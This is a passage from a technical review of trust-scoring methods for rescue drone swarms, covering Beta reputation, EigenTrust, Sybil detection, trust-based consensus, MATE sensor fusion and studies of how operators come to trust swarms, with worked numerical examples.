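Decaying both parameters is harmless if the program also checks α + β, which measures how much evidence remains. Bhatt and colleagues use only the mean when the swarm elects a cluster leader, adding it in a weighted sum to terms for battery charge and number of neighbours. A drone that has been out of sight for an hour can therefore be considered for leader with the same trust score as one that has behaved well throughout.

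Their algorithm adds each new event before applying the decay, so the decay affects the score only from the second event after a silence. Suppose an attacker captures drone 17 during a silence that reduces the old weight to 10 percent, and the drone then misbehaves once. The parameters go from (19, 3) to (19, 4) and then to (1.9, 0.4), for a score of 0.83. If the algorithm applied the decay first, they would go to (1.9, 0.3) and then to (1.9, 1.3), for a score of 0.59.

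Returning to the prior also has a drawback, because bad records fade along with good ones. A drone with 2 good and 18 bad observations scores 0.14. If it stays silent until 10 percent of its record remains, it scores 0.30, and eventually its score matches a newcomer's. With the method of Bhatt and colleagues, it would stay at 0.14. A designer could let good records fade and keep excluded drones on a separate list until somebody has inspected them.

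Bhatt and colleagues tested the whole protocol in a simulation of 100 drones. It identified and suppressed about 80 percent of the malicious drones early on, and it delivered 70 percent of messages while some drones were deliberately dropping them. They don't report how many legitimate drones it misidentified as malicious, or how it performed without the decay rule, so the test provides little evidence about that rule's effect.

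### Setting test tasks

A swarm member's record grows only when it does something a neighbour can judge, which may not happen often. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the swarm's manager create more of these occasions by mixing short test tasks with the real ones. For example, the manager could order a drone to fly quickly to a given place, then measure how late it arrives and how far from the target it stops. Wang and colleagues expect a malicious drone to arrive late or stop short because it is saving energy for a later attack.

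The manager uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the drone is legitimate. Suppose four drones in five are legitimate, and that legitimate drones pass a test 90 percent of the time and malicious ones 50 percent. One pass raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.88, five passes in a row raise it to 0.99, and one failure at the start lowers it to 0.44. The manager admits drones with a high probability, rejects those with a low one, and refers the cases in between to the drone's neighbours, which pool their records of it. Good conduct in those records builds trust that fades with time, while bad conduct brings an extra penalty.

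The method works only if malicious drones do worse in tests than other drones. If they also pass 90 percent of the time, the probability stays at 0.8 no matter how many tests the manager sets. A drone that can tell tests from real tasks could behave well only in the tests, which is presumably why the manager mixes the two.

The final probability also has a narrower meaning than the Beta score. It concerns only whether the drone is hostile to the swarm, so it may not reveal a fogged camera. To test the camera, the rescue service could hide a dummy in a square and send the drone over it.

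Wang and colleagues simulated 500 drones, of which 20 percent were malicious insiders. Their complete system, which also defends against false satellite signals and attacks that spread from drone to drone, had lower defence costs than the alternatives they compared it with. They attribute part of this result to the trust scores. But because they report no detection rate for the test tasks and didn't run the system without the trust scores, the simulation doesn't show whether the tests work.

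### One score for the whole swarm

The methods so far let each drone hold its own opinion of drone 17, while EigenTrust computes a single score that all of them share. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina) introduced it for file-sharing networks, where some users pass off fake files as real ones. Each member rates every other member by counting its good experiences with that member and subtracting the bad ones. It replaces negative results with zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. The algorithm then averages these ratings, giving more weight to raters who themselves have high scores. Since the scores depend on one another, it repeats the calculation until they settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 members. In every round it also gives a fixed share of trust to a few members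 known to be reliable, so that a group of malicious members can't keep all the trust among themselves by rating one another highly.

Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in how they scale the ratings. A member that others have never dealt with gets the same zero as one that performed badly for them. The scores are also only relative. Each drone would score about 0.02 in a swarm of 50 equally good drones or 50 equally mediocre ones. A drone can use these scores to choose the better of two relays, but it can't compare them with a threshold of 0.9.

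EigenTrust also assumes that members who provide good files give honest ratings, whereas subjective logic scores the two kinds of conduct separately.

### Choosing for weak links and little memory

Local Beta scores are the best starting point when drones often lose contact. For each neighbour, a drone needs to store only two counts and the time of the last update, and it can compute its opinion from the counts when needed. Forgetting takes no extra memory because the drone shrinks the counts instead of keeping a log of past events. On a small processor, the update that Bhatt and colleagues describe took 0.08 milliseconds, compared with 3.5 milliseconds for checking a digital signature.

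Song and Barber (2026), in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks*, report that Bayesian models of this kind cope well with few interactions and noisy data. They also describe a shift in their field toward machine learning, helped by large datasets, but a rescue swarm on its first flight has no such dataset.

Weak links make lost messages unreliable evidence of bad conduct. A drone behind a ridge loses messages even when it is working correctly, and a neighbour that counts every loss as bad conduct will eventually give it a low trust score. In the simulation by Bhatt and colleagues, 8 percent of messages were lost even without an attacker. If the ridge blocks three messages in ten, a drone that behaves perfectly will end up with a score near 0.7. Its neighbours should count lost messages against it only when the loss rate is clearly higher than the link would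 explain.

Recommendations justify the radio time they use when drones often meet drones they have no record of, as happens when two parts of a swarm rejoin. If the drones lack the memory to track which drone observed what, averaging is the safer way to combine reports, because it errs by leaving too much uncertainty. Forgetting by time, with a return to the prior, suits drones that can be damaged or captured while out of sight. If faults appear only as a drone works, forgetting by observation makes more sense, because a good drone then keeps its score while it recharges.

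Test tasks need a manager within radio range and battery power to spare, so the best time to run them is before the drones leave the base. EigenTrust needs repeated exchanges across the whole swarm. If the swarm splits in two, each half can compute scores only for its own members, and only if it contains at least one of the members trusted from the start. The scores from the two halves aren't comparable, because each half's scores add up to 1. The base could run EigenTrust between flights, when all the drones are back in contact, and use the ranking to choose relays for the next flight.

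## Scoring swarm members from physical signals and shared sensor data

A drone that has just joined the swarm has no record of conduct, and an attacker may capture a drone with an excellent record. Drones can also check one another by locating the source of each radio message and by comparing sensor data, since two drones above the same street should see the same things.

Gil and colleagues, whose survey has since appeared in *Proceedings of the IEEE*, call such a measure *cy-trust*. *Do You Trust Me?*, an article from Harvard's engineering school, describes cy-trust as a value from 0 to 1 that one agent assigns to another agent or to a stream of data. This value sets how strongly the information influences the agent's decisions. The agent bases it on evidence from sensors, context, behaviour on the network and past experience. If drone 17 reports that it is above the school, drone 31 can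 point a camera there or measure where the signal is coming from. In one attack the article describes, a hacked robot in a search-and-rescue fleet reports a false location, which leaves a gap in the search.

The definition allows many ways to calculate trust, and the right one depends on the task. Gil and colleagues distinguish tasks in which agents compute something together, such as a common heading, from tasks in which they pool what they sense. Radio signals have proved useful for joint computation, and overlapping camera or laser views for pooled sensing.

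### Many names on one radio

In a Sybil attack, one device pretends to be many. Suppose ten drones choose a heading by averaging their proposals, and all ten propose 90 degrees. An attacker who proposes 180 degrees moves the average to 98 under one name and to 135 under ten. If the attacker has stolen ten keys, all ten messages carry valid signatures.

The receiver can still detect the trick from the radio signal. A transmission reaches the receiver in a straight line and also by bouncing off walls and the ground. The receiver can use the resulting changes in the signal to work out how much power arrives from each direction, called the signal's *direction profile*. In *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021) describe how members of their group used such profiles in earlier work. Messages from the same transmitter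 have very similar profiles, so ten names with nearly identical profiles probably share a radio. The receiver turns this comparison into a number close to 0 for a name that seems to share a transmitter and close to 1 for a name that seems to have its own.

Gil's laboratory at Harvard has tried this on real robots. A blue team tries to agree on something, such as a heading for travelling as a platoon, while a red team invents identities to push the blue robots off course. Each blue robot analyses the wireless signals it receives, works out which identities come from the same source, and gives each identity a trust score. Over time the blue robots learn which identities to ignore, and they carry on with their task. Harvard SEAS's account shows that the approach can work on physical robots, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how reliable the approach is.

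A direction profile, like a signature, shows where a message came from but not whether it is true, so a captured drone that sends false messages under a single name would still score close to 1. Two honest drones flying close together might also have similar profiles and look suspicious.

### Reaching agreement among malicious agents

Before Yemini and colleagues, most work on agreement under attack used only the data that agents exchanged. With that data alone, legitimate agents are guaranteed to agree only if the malicious agents number fewer than half the network's *connectivity*, which is the number of separate paths between its worst-connected pair of agents.

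For example, suppose drone 8 receives drone 31's value over four separate paths, two of which pass through malicious drones. If the malicious drones substitute the same false value, drone 8 receives two copies of each value and cannot determine from the messages alone which is right.

Yemini and colleagues add evidence from outside the messages. In their method, each message comes with a trust observation between 0 and 1, such as the number from the direction profile. The receiver subtracts 1/2 from each observation and adds up the results for each neighbour:

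β = (α₁ − 1/2) + (α₂ − 1/2) + … + (α_T − 1/2)

Here α₁ to α_T are the observations of one neighbour so far. At each step, a drone trusts every neighbour whose sum is zero or more. If drone 8 has observations of 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for drone 31, the sum is 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5, so it trusts drone 31. If its observations for another name are 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the sum is −0.5, so it ignores that name's value.

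Drone 8 then averages its own value with those of the neighbours it has kept, using a parameter κ to limit their influence. With κ = 10 and four trusted neighbours, each neighbour gets a weight of 0.1 and drone 8's own value gets the remaining 0.6.

Yemini and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the legitimate agents will agree however many malicious agents there are. The legitimate agents must form a connected network among themselves. The observations must be independent of one another and average more than 1/2 for legitimate neighbours and less than 1/2 for malicious ones. The proof also assumes a known limit on the values that agents can send, because a value outside that limit would reveal its sender as malicious.

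Under these conditions, with probability 1, every agent will classify all its neighbours correctly from some point on. But the agents could still agree on a distorted average, because malicious agents can influence it before the others exclude them. Yemini and colleagues therefore have the agents collect observations for a while before averaging. Waiting longer reduces the likely distortion.

In the simulations, 15 legitimate agents faced up to 30 malicious ones, each linked to every legitimate agent. Under the classical limit, that network could have tolerated only two malicious agents. The observations were weak, averaging 0.55 for legitimate neighbours and 0.45 for malicious ones. In one attack, all the malicious agents sent the most extreme value allowed. In another, they stayed close to the legitimate average and gradually pulled it away, which is harder to detect from the data. When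 the agents waited 150 steps before averaging, the final value was almost exactly right in every case. When they waited 100 steps, the error was small, even with 30 malicious agents.

The method exceeds the classical limit only because it uses evidence that the classical result doesn't include. These simulations drew the trust observations at random from distributions that met the conditions, so they test what a swarm can do with such observations but not whether radios can supply them.

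### How many observations are enough

Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit on how often an average of independent observations will mislead. If observations between 0 and 1 have a true average of 1/2 + d, the probability that their sum, after subtracting 1/2 from each, is negative after T observations is at most

exp(−2d²T)

If observations of legitimate drones average 0.6, then d is 0.1 and the probability of misclassifying a legitimate drone is at most exp(−0.02T), or about 1 percent when T = 230. The same limit applies to the probability of accepting a malicious drone if observations of malicious drones average 0.4.

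One percent per link is too much for a large swarm. With 10,000 links, it would allow about 100 mistakes. To keep the probability of even one mistake below 1 percent, it is enough to keep each link's probability below one in a million, because at worst the probabilities add up, like the doubts in an assurance case. This requires

T = ln(1,000,000) / 0.02 ≈ 691

So 10,000 times as many links need only three times as many observations. The quality of the observations matters more:

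| Average observation of a legitimate drone | Observations for 1% error on one link | Observations for 1% error over 10,000 links |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 921 | 2,763 |
| 0.6 | 230 | 691 |
| 0.8 | 26 | 77 |

At ten messages a second, 691 observations take a little over a minute. But the 1 percent chance of a mistake applies only to the moment after the 691st observation, and a sum that is positive then may still fall below zero later. Adding up the probabilities for all later moments gives a total about 50 times as large, so the drones would need about 887 observations for a 99 percent chance of making no mistake from then on.

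Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound because it doesn't account for how much the observations vary. In the simulations, d was 0.05, so the bound on the error probability after 150 steps was 47 percent. Even for the most variable observations, which had a standard deviation of 0.17, the normal approximation gives an error probability of about 0.02 percent. Yemini and colleagues give sharper formulas for designers who know the variance.

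Those formulas still assume independence. If nothing moves and every ten observations in a row are copies of the same measurement, 230 observations carry only as much information as 23 independent ones, and the limit on the error rises from 1 percent to 63 percent. Yemini and colleagues expect radio noise to be independent from one moment to the next, but accept that this may fail if the robots and their surroundings stay perfectly still. They call that case uncommon, though it may be more common for drones that hover over rubble.

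When links are correlated, the sum of the error probabilities still limits the chance of at least one mistake, but several mistakes may happen at once. If a collapsed building distorts drone 17's signal to all its neighbours, they may all reject the drone at the same time.

Bias is worse than correlation because more observations don't correct it. If a ridge lowers an honest drone's observations to an average of 0.48, its sum will fall and its neighbours will become increasingly certain that it is malicious. Similarly, an attacker that raises its own average to 0.52 will seem increasingly honest to them. The proofs assume that there is no such bias.

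They also assume that the set of malicious agents never changes. A drone that behaves honestly for 691 observations at an average of 0.6 builds up a sum of about 69. If an attacker then captures it and its observations fall to an average of 0.4, its neighbours will keep trusting it for about another 691 observations, because the sum gives old and new observations equal weight.

### Starting before the scores are certain

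Waiting for enough observations is awkward in a rescue, and the right waiting time depends on how good the observations are, which the drones may not know. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, let the robots start at once but stay close to their own starting values until they have more evidence. At each step, a robot's new value is

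λ × (its starting value) + (1 − λ) × (the average of its own and its trusted neighbours' current values)

The weight λ starts high and shrinks toward zero. Trust determines which neighbours enter the average, and 1 − λ represents the robot's confidence in that choice. In the main tests, λ was 0.9 × exp(−γt), where t is the number of steps so far and γ sets how fast λ shrinks. If drone 8 starts at 90 degrees and some false names have raised its trusted average to 130, it moves only to 94 when λ is 0.9. With γ = 0.015, λ falls to 0.20 after 100 steps and 0.04 after 200.

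Yemini's method is the special case in which λ stays at 1 during the waiting time and then drops to 0. The designer can instead lower λ gradually. A slower decline brings the robots closer to the right value, but they take longer to agree.

Ballotta and colleagues simulated two platoons of ten vehicles that had to merge and agree on a speed between 0 and 40. Ten malicious vehicles all kept sending 40. The legitimate vehicles had so few links between them that removing any one would have split them into two groups. Methods that compare the data to discard suspicious values need a much denser network, and checking whether a network is dense enough is computationally hard. About 35 percent of the trust observations for legitimate vehicles and 40 percent of those for malicious ones were wrong.

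The researchers ran each method 1,000 times and counted a run as failed if the vehicles ended more than 0.1 from the right speed after 1,200 steps. For a waiting time of 200 steps, they picked the γ that produced the closest share of failures, which was 0.015. They then compared how bad the errors were:

| | Waiting 200 steps | Gradual decline, γ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| Average final error, all runs | 0.14 | 0.027 |
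| Average final error, failed runs | 4.1 | 0.58 |

The failures are smaller but not fewer. A vehicle off by 0.58 can probably still merge, but one off by 4.1 may not be able to.

One remaining weakness is that someone has to choose γ in advance for the whole swarm, ideally knowing how informative the observations will be. If each robot adjusts its own λ, the swarm can miss the right average even with no attackers. Ballotta and colleagues also assume that messages arrive instantly and without errors, so the method would need more work before a swarm behind a ridge could use it. Correlated observations are less of an obstacle. The robots will still eventually classify one another correctly if each new observation tends to favor the correct classification regardless of what came before, but the figures of 230 and 691 no longer apply.

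### Comparing what agents see

None of this would catch a captured drone that reports a survivor where there is none, or hides one who is there. To catch such false reports, other agents need to look at the same place. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) proposes the *Multi-Agent Trust Estimator* (MATE) for cars and roadside sensors in a city. Each agent sends a central computer its position, the area it can see, and a list of *tracks*, which are objects it has detected and followed over time. The attacker is an insider with valid keys who can add false objects, remove real ones or shift their positions.

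MATE keeps separate scores for agents and tracks. An agent's score estimates how closely its information agrees with physical laws and with what trusted agents report. A track's score estimates whether the object exists and whether its recorded position and motion are right. Each score is a Beta distribution, like those used to tally good and bad conduct, and MATE updates it with each new frame of sensor data.

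Before each update, MATE reduces the influence of the old scores. The designer chooses whether a score moves back toward its starting value, moves toward 0.5, or keeps its mean but becomes less certain. These scores can therefore reflect a change in an agent's behaviour, unlike the sums in the consensus method.

The central computer then traces rays through each agent's laser measurements to work out what the agent should have seen. Earlier systems often gave every sensor a circular field of view, which would unfairly penalise a car for missing a pedestrian behind a van. MATE compares the visible area with the agent's list and produces *pseudomeasurements*, so called because no sensor measures trust directly. Each one has a value and a confidence, both from 0 to 1.

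| What happened | Evidence about the track | Evidence about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports the object | Value 1, with the agent's score as confidence | Value equal to the track's score |
| The object is in view, but the agent doesn't report it | Value 0, with the agent's score as confidence | Value equal to 1 minus the track's score |
| The object is out of view | None | None |

For the evidence about agents, the confidence is 1 minus the variance of the track's score, so a well-established track counts for slightly more.

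Finally, MATE adds confidence × value to α, the count of good evidence, and confidence × (1 − value) to β, the count of bad evidence. It updates the tracks' scores first and then uses them to update the agents' scores.

Suppose drone 17 reports a survivor in a square that drones 31 and 40 can also see, and neither of them reports anyone. The three drones have scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. The new track starts with α = 1 and β = 1. Drone 17's report adds 0.6 to α, and the other two drones add 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 to β. The track's score becomes

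1.6 / (1.6 + 2.7) = 0.37

If drone 17 starts with α = 6 and β = 4, this evidence lowers its score from 0.60 to 0.58. If drone 31 starts with α = 9 and β = 1, its score also falls, from 0.90 to 0.88, because disagreeing with a track whose score is 0.37 gives it a value of only 0.63. If the disagreement continues, the track's score keeps falling, so drone 17 continues to lose trust and drone 31 eventually regains it.

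MATE can also give extra weight to bad evidence, because an agent should gain trust slowly and lose it quickly. With double weight, the survivor's score would be 0.27 instead of 0.37. This is sensible when the main danger is a false obstacle that makes a car brake, but a rescue service might prefer the opposite. If drone 17 is the only one with a good angle on a real survivor, the extra weight makes its crucial report more likely to be dismissed. Hallyburton and Pajic recommend flagging a low-scoring track and keeping it on file. In a rescue, the flag should probably also trigger a check by another drone.

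MATE also uses the scores to update the shared estimates of where objects are. When an agent reports an object's position, the central computer normally corrects its own estimate. MATE makes that correction smaller if the agent has a low score, so a distrusted agent can't easily shift the estimated position of a real object to the wrong place.

### What happened under attack

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in CARLA, a driving simulator, at busy junctions where vehicles and buildings blocked part of the view. They recorded scenes without attacks, then altered the data to create hundreds of attacked versions, choosing the victims and the attack details at random. They tuned MATE's parameters on these versions and reported three case studies with four agents each.

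They measured the quality of the shared picture with OSPA, a standard error score that combines position errors with a penalty for having the wrong number of objects. In one case, an attacker added stationary false objects to a single agent's data, and MATE removed 94 percent of the error this caused. In another, attackers added moving false objects to the data of two of the four agents. The error in those agents' own pictures rose from about 1.2 to more than 7, and MATE removed 76 percent of the extra error in the shared picture.

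That second result may look surprising, since half the agents were compromised. But the attackers don't seem to have invented the same objects, so other agents could contradict each false one. Hallyburton and Pajic warn that coordinated attackers would be harder to catch, and the update rule shows why. If drones 17 and 18 each have a score of 0.6 and report the same false survivor, and only drone 31 can see that the square is empty, the track scores

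2.2 / (2.2 + 1.9) = 0.54

The false survivor is now more credible than not, and drone 31 loses more trust than either attacker. One agent's evidence about a track can weigh at most 1, unless negative evidence gets extra weight. Without that extra weight, drone 31 can't outweigh two attackers whose scores add up to 1.2, however good its record is.

In the remaining case, an attacker hid two real objects from one agent. The shared picture hardly changed, even without MATE, because other agents could see the objects. MATE still quickly lowered the compromised agent's score, which could help if the attacker later hid something that no other agent could see.

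Hallyburton and Pajic also report trust accuracies of 87 percent for agents and 92 percent for tracks in the first case. They measure accuracy as the area above or below a cumulative distribution curve. For a score between 0 and 1, that area equals the mean score of an honest agent, or 1 minus the mean score of a compromised one. An accuracy of 87 percent therefore means that honest agents scored about 0.87 and compromised ones about 0.13, or some other combination with the same average accuracy. The figure is not the share of agents that MATE classified correctly, and it doesn't show that agents with a score of 0.87 are right 87 percent of the time.

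The tests left out attacks on the field of view. An attacker who hides a pedestrian could also claim that a van was blocking the view, in which case there would be no reason for MATE to lower the agent's score. Hallyburton and Pajic expect such lies to cause detectable disagreements. They also can't prove that the scores will settle on the right values, because an attack may begin at any time.

### Doing without a central computer

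MATE needs a central computer that everyone trusts, which a swarm may not have. *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) moves the calculation onto the drones. It describes this version as a *hidden Markov model*, a model of something that changes over time and that an observer can infer only from indirect evidence. Here trust is hidden, and the evidence is the agreement or disagreement between tracks. MATE has the same mathematical form. The difference is that each drone now keeps its own scores for its neighbours and for the objects they report, so two drones may disagree about drone 17.

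The field of view is easier to calculate from the air. Each drone has a stabilised camera that points straight down, and Hallyburton and Pajic assume that nothing blocks its view. That assumption holds for cars on an open street, but not for someone under a collapsed roof.

Each drone combines its neighbours' position estimates using their scores as weights, scaled to add up to 1. Suppose three drones with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 place a survivor 10, 12 and 40 metres along a street, and all three estimates are equally precise. A plain average gives 20.7 metres. The trust-weighted average gives 12.6 metres, compared with 10.9 if the third drone's estimate were excluded. The consensus method would have excluded that drone completely. Gradual weighting does less harm when the swarm wrongly distrusts a drone that is sending accurate data, but it also lets a drone known to send false data keep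 some influence on the result.

To test this version, Hallyburton and Pajic used CARLA to simulate 50 drones over a town. In a case study with 25 of them, attackers began adding false objects after 1.5 seconds. Precision, the share of reported objects that really exist, fell at first with or without trust scores. With trust scores, it returned to roughly its earlier level once the drones had identified the sources of the false objects. As the researchers increased the share of compromised drones, both the shared picture and the trust scores became less accurate, but the picture stayed better than without trust scores.

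Accuracy also improved steadily as the number of drones rose from 10 to 50, because more of their views overlapped. In one layout of ten drones, one drone's view overlapped with those of four others, but another's overlapped with none, so no other drone could judge it. Starting scores matter most when there is little overlap, and wrong ones can then hide a fault. The simulation ignored delays and lost messages on the grounds that software can buffer and resend the data, but that won't help a drone that has to decide before it regains contact.

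The rescue plan would give this method almost no overlapping reports to compare, because it sends each drone to a different square and the others rarely check a "clear" report. Sending two drones to every square would expose disagreements but might not settle them. If two drones each have a score of 0.8 and only one reports a survivor, the track scores exactly 0.5. A third drone would usually break the tie, but with three drones per square, the swarm could search only about a third as many squares at a time.

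## Measuring how far operators and AI agents rely on others

Even if the swarm has an accurate score for drone 17, the operator may rely on the drone too much or too little. Finding out requires measuring both how much she relies on it and how much she should. Many experiments with operators measure only actual reliance.

### Asking people and watching them

The easiest method is to ask operators how much they trust the machine. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* that researchers usually give trust questionnaires between missions or at the end, because answering a dozen questions would interrupt the operator's work. Her answers may then differ from how she felt during the mission, such as when she accepted a bad route. Most questionnaires also measure mainly whether she finds the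 machine trustworthy, and she may find it trustworthy but still not want to take a risk on it.

Researchers can record behaviour without interrupting anyone. They commonly treat accepting advice unread as a sign of high trust, checking it first as a sign of fairly low trust, and rejecting it unread as a sign of very low trust. But each action can have other causes. An overloaded operator may accept advice she distrusts because she has no time to check it, and an operator confident in her own skill may reject advice from a system she trusts.

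Interventions are ambiguous too, because an operator who intervenes may have lost trust or changed plans. Li's 2019 master's thesis at the University of Pittsburgh, *A Computational Model of Human Trust in Supervisory Control of Robotic Swarms*, treats small corrections to a swarm's heading as signs of lost trust and large ones as changes of plan. When participants steered the swarm themselves, their trust averaged 4.79 during small corrections and 5.11 during large ones, on a scale from −10 to 10. The difference is small, and although it was statistically significant, the test treated more than a million readings from 20 people as independent.

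Researchers can record heart rate, eye movements and brain activity continuously, but the equipment is often expensive or intrusive. They also need another measure of trust to learn what the signals mean.

### A search-and-rescue experiment

Hartzler and colleagues collected ratings during missions. Their 28 participants used four or eight simulated drones to find 20 survivors of a tornado in Houston and bring them supplies. Each participant flew four 12-minute missions. The system recommended routes, and its recommendations switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. A poor route might lead through smoke or out of the search area. Participants rated their trust in the recommendations from 1 to 5 and could change the rating at any time by pressing a key.

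The system presented 841 sets of recommendations. Participants checked 81 percent of them, rejected 96 sets unread and accepted 23 unread. They were more likely to accept a set unread when the latest rating was high, so the ratings were somewhat related to behaviour. However, Hartzler and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the ratings and how well participants did in the mission.

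They think people checked so often because they had time to. Checking was also sensible, since the recommendations were poor for half of each mission. On the usual behavioural scale, checking counts as fairly low trust, which was about the right level for this system.

Participants who saw poor recommendations at the start of a mission rejected more good recommendations over the whole mission than those who saw good ones first. Participants also often ignored the on-screen prompt for the live rating until a researcher reminded them.

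In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) tried the rating in a more realistic setting. Their 28 participants, half of them military pilots, directed four uncrewed aircraft from an F-16 simulator. Scielzo and Lin report that the results confirmed the rating is useful for diagnosing trust. They also fitted wrist sensors, but lost much of the data because of the simulator's metal shell. More broadly, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2026), who tested 17 US military aviators, say it is still unclear how well stated trust matches actual use of automation.

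### When some of the swarm fails

Operators often judge a swarm by how it moves as a group, so one faulty member can affect their trust in the whole swarm. Pang and Liu (2020), in *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*, showed 50 online volunteers videos of six simulated drones, one of which had a weak motor that slowed it and pushed it sideways. Under the ordinary control rule, each drone averages its neighbours' motion with its own, so the fault pulled the whole swarm off course. Pang and Liu's repair method makes drones give less weight to neighbours with low trust levels, which the researchers had estimated from an earlier study of human trust.

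When the swarm had to divert to a car accident, mean trust rose from 2.18 out of 5 with the faulty behaviour to 4.08 after the repair. For a planned move between two inspection sites, it rose from 1.94 to 3.83. People were right to trust the repaired swarm more, because it ended 3.2 metres from the accident instead of 9.8. But a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to any particular distance or success rate, so we can't tell whether 4.08 was the right amount of trust. The volunteers also made no decision that depended on the swarm.

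They were poor at finding the fault. In the planned move, 51 percent identified the part of the swarm that contained the failed drone, but only 11 percent identified the drone itself. Yet on average they rated the task as fairly easy. The repair didn't fix the motor, so an operator who trusts the repaired swarm might send the faulty drone off alone, where it has no neighbours to keep it on course.

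Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, distinguishes *component-specific trust* from *system-wide trust*. If a car's cruise control fails, a driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while a driver with system-wide trust also trusts the car's other automated functions less.

August Capiola of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues have looked for system-wide trust in swarms. In their 2020 study, participants watched recordings of swarms searching for targets and were less willing to rely on a swarm when more of its robots had failed. These participants had no control over the swarm and no stake in the result. Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues addressed both limitations in *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions*, in which 23 people steered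 a simulated swarm of 256 robots and earned ten cents for each target it found. One minute into each trial, between 5 and 50 percent of the robots failed, and the participant could then change the swarm's heading once.

The average trustworthiness rating was 3.67 out of 5 when 5 percent of the robots failed and 3.09 when half did, but the effect of failures wasn't statistically significant. The pandemic had cut recruitment short, so the study was too small to determine whether failures affected the ratings. A later online experiment found that people were less willing to rely on swarms with more failures, even after controlling for how many targets the swarms found.

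Hamdan and colleagues also timed how long people waited before changing the heading. The correlation between waiting time and the trustworthiness rating was −0.01, so the ratings did not help predict when someone would step in.

Fighter pilots responded differently. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports on an experiment in which 13 experienced pilots monitored four uncrewed aircraft from a cockpit simulator. An unreliable aircraft didn't significantly lower their trust in the reliable ones, though 13 pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect. The results also may not conflict, since four separate aircraft are much easier to keep track of than 256 dots.

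System-wide trust is sometimes justified. If drone 17's camera fails because the whole batch was bad, an operator is right to lose trust in all 50 drones. But if drone 17 hits a power line, that is only weak evidence about the other drones.

### Estimating trust during a mission

Operators can't keep stopping to report their trust, so researchers have built models that estimate it from what operators do and see. Li's model is a *Kalman filter*, a standard method for tracking something hidden by predicting its value and correcting the prediction with noisy evidence. The prediction uses the operator's commands. The correction uses what the display showed earlier, with a fitted delay of about ten seconds, because people need time to take it in.

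Here is one update, using a single display signal and values within the ranges that Li considered. Suppose the model puts the operator's trust at 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a variance of 0.1. She then corrects the swarm's heading, which for this operator counts as a drop of 0.05:

predicted trust = 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65

The variance rises by 0.001 to 0.101, because her trust may also have changed for reasons the model doesn't include.

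Ten seconds earlier, the swarm's performance had improved, which the model codes as +1. The model assumes that this signal equals 0.1 times her trust, plus noise with a variance of 1. It therefore expected 0.065, and the signal was higher by 0.935. The *gain* sets how much of that difference to use:

gain = (0.101 × 0.1) / (0.1² × 0.101 + 1) = 0.0101

new trust = 0.65 + 0.0101 × 0.935 = 0.659

The variance falls very slightly, to 0.1009. In this update, the operator's command moved the estimate about five times as far as the good news did. The model repeats the process every second. The full model also uses how much the robots' headings vary and how large an area they cover.

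Li tested the model on 20 people who directed 32 simulated robots and reported their trust with a slider. Its typical error was between 0.10 and 0.12 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 for the better of two earlier models. But Li fitted the model to each person's first two trials and gave it the average trust that person had reported in those trials. Li didn't compare the model with simply guessing that each person's trust stays at their own average, which a fair test would include.

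An accurate estimate of trust doesn't show whether that trust is deserved. On average, people trusted the swarm more when they steered it themselves than when it ran on its own, and it also found more targets when they steered it (74 compared with 56). Within each control mode, however, trust was almost unrelated to the number of targets found. Li concludes that the swarm's appearance influenced people more than its performance did, so an operator may trust a swarm because its formation looks tidy.

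Li's filter also applies the same factors to good and bad performance. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which the two can affect trust differently. It fits the model to data from 51 people who solved subtraction problems while supervising a simulated ring of robots searching for survivors. About 59 percent fell into an "ambivalent" group, whose trust persisted about equally after good and bad performance. Another 33 percent were "pessimistic", losing trust quickly and regaining it slowly, and 8 percent, or about four people, were "optimistic" and did the opposite.

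Models for these groups had smaller worst-case errors than one model for everyone. For the pessimists and optimists, the group models also did better than individual models, which had overfitted to a single session. If this holds up in larger samples, a short trial might be enough to place a new operator in a group.

### Comparing reliance with performance

Researchers need to know how often a machine is right to judge whether reliance on it is warranted. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes a task in which a simulated system looks for troops in satellite data and is right 67 percent of the time in one condition and 84 percent in another. Participants don't know these figures, but they can review the evidence behind each answer.

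Suppose the rescue operator receives 100 "clear" reports. She gains 1 point for accepting a correct report, loses 9 for accepting a wrong one, and scores 0 for sending a drone over the square again. She can study the pictures before deciding, but loses 0.3 points for each report she checks this way. After studying the pictures, she accepts 39 in 40 correct reports and 1 in 10 wrong ones.

| What the operator does | Score if 80 reports are right | Score if 99 are right |
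|---|---|---|
| Accepts every report unread | −100 | 90 |
| Accepts 80 percent unread, at random | −80 | 72 |
| Studies the pictures every time | 30 | 66 |
| Refuses every report | 0 | 0 |

The operator who accepts every report shows the most trust. She gets the worst score with the less reliable drone and the best score with the more reliable one, so high trust can't count as success in itself.

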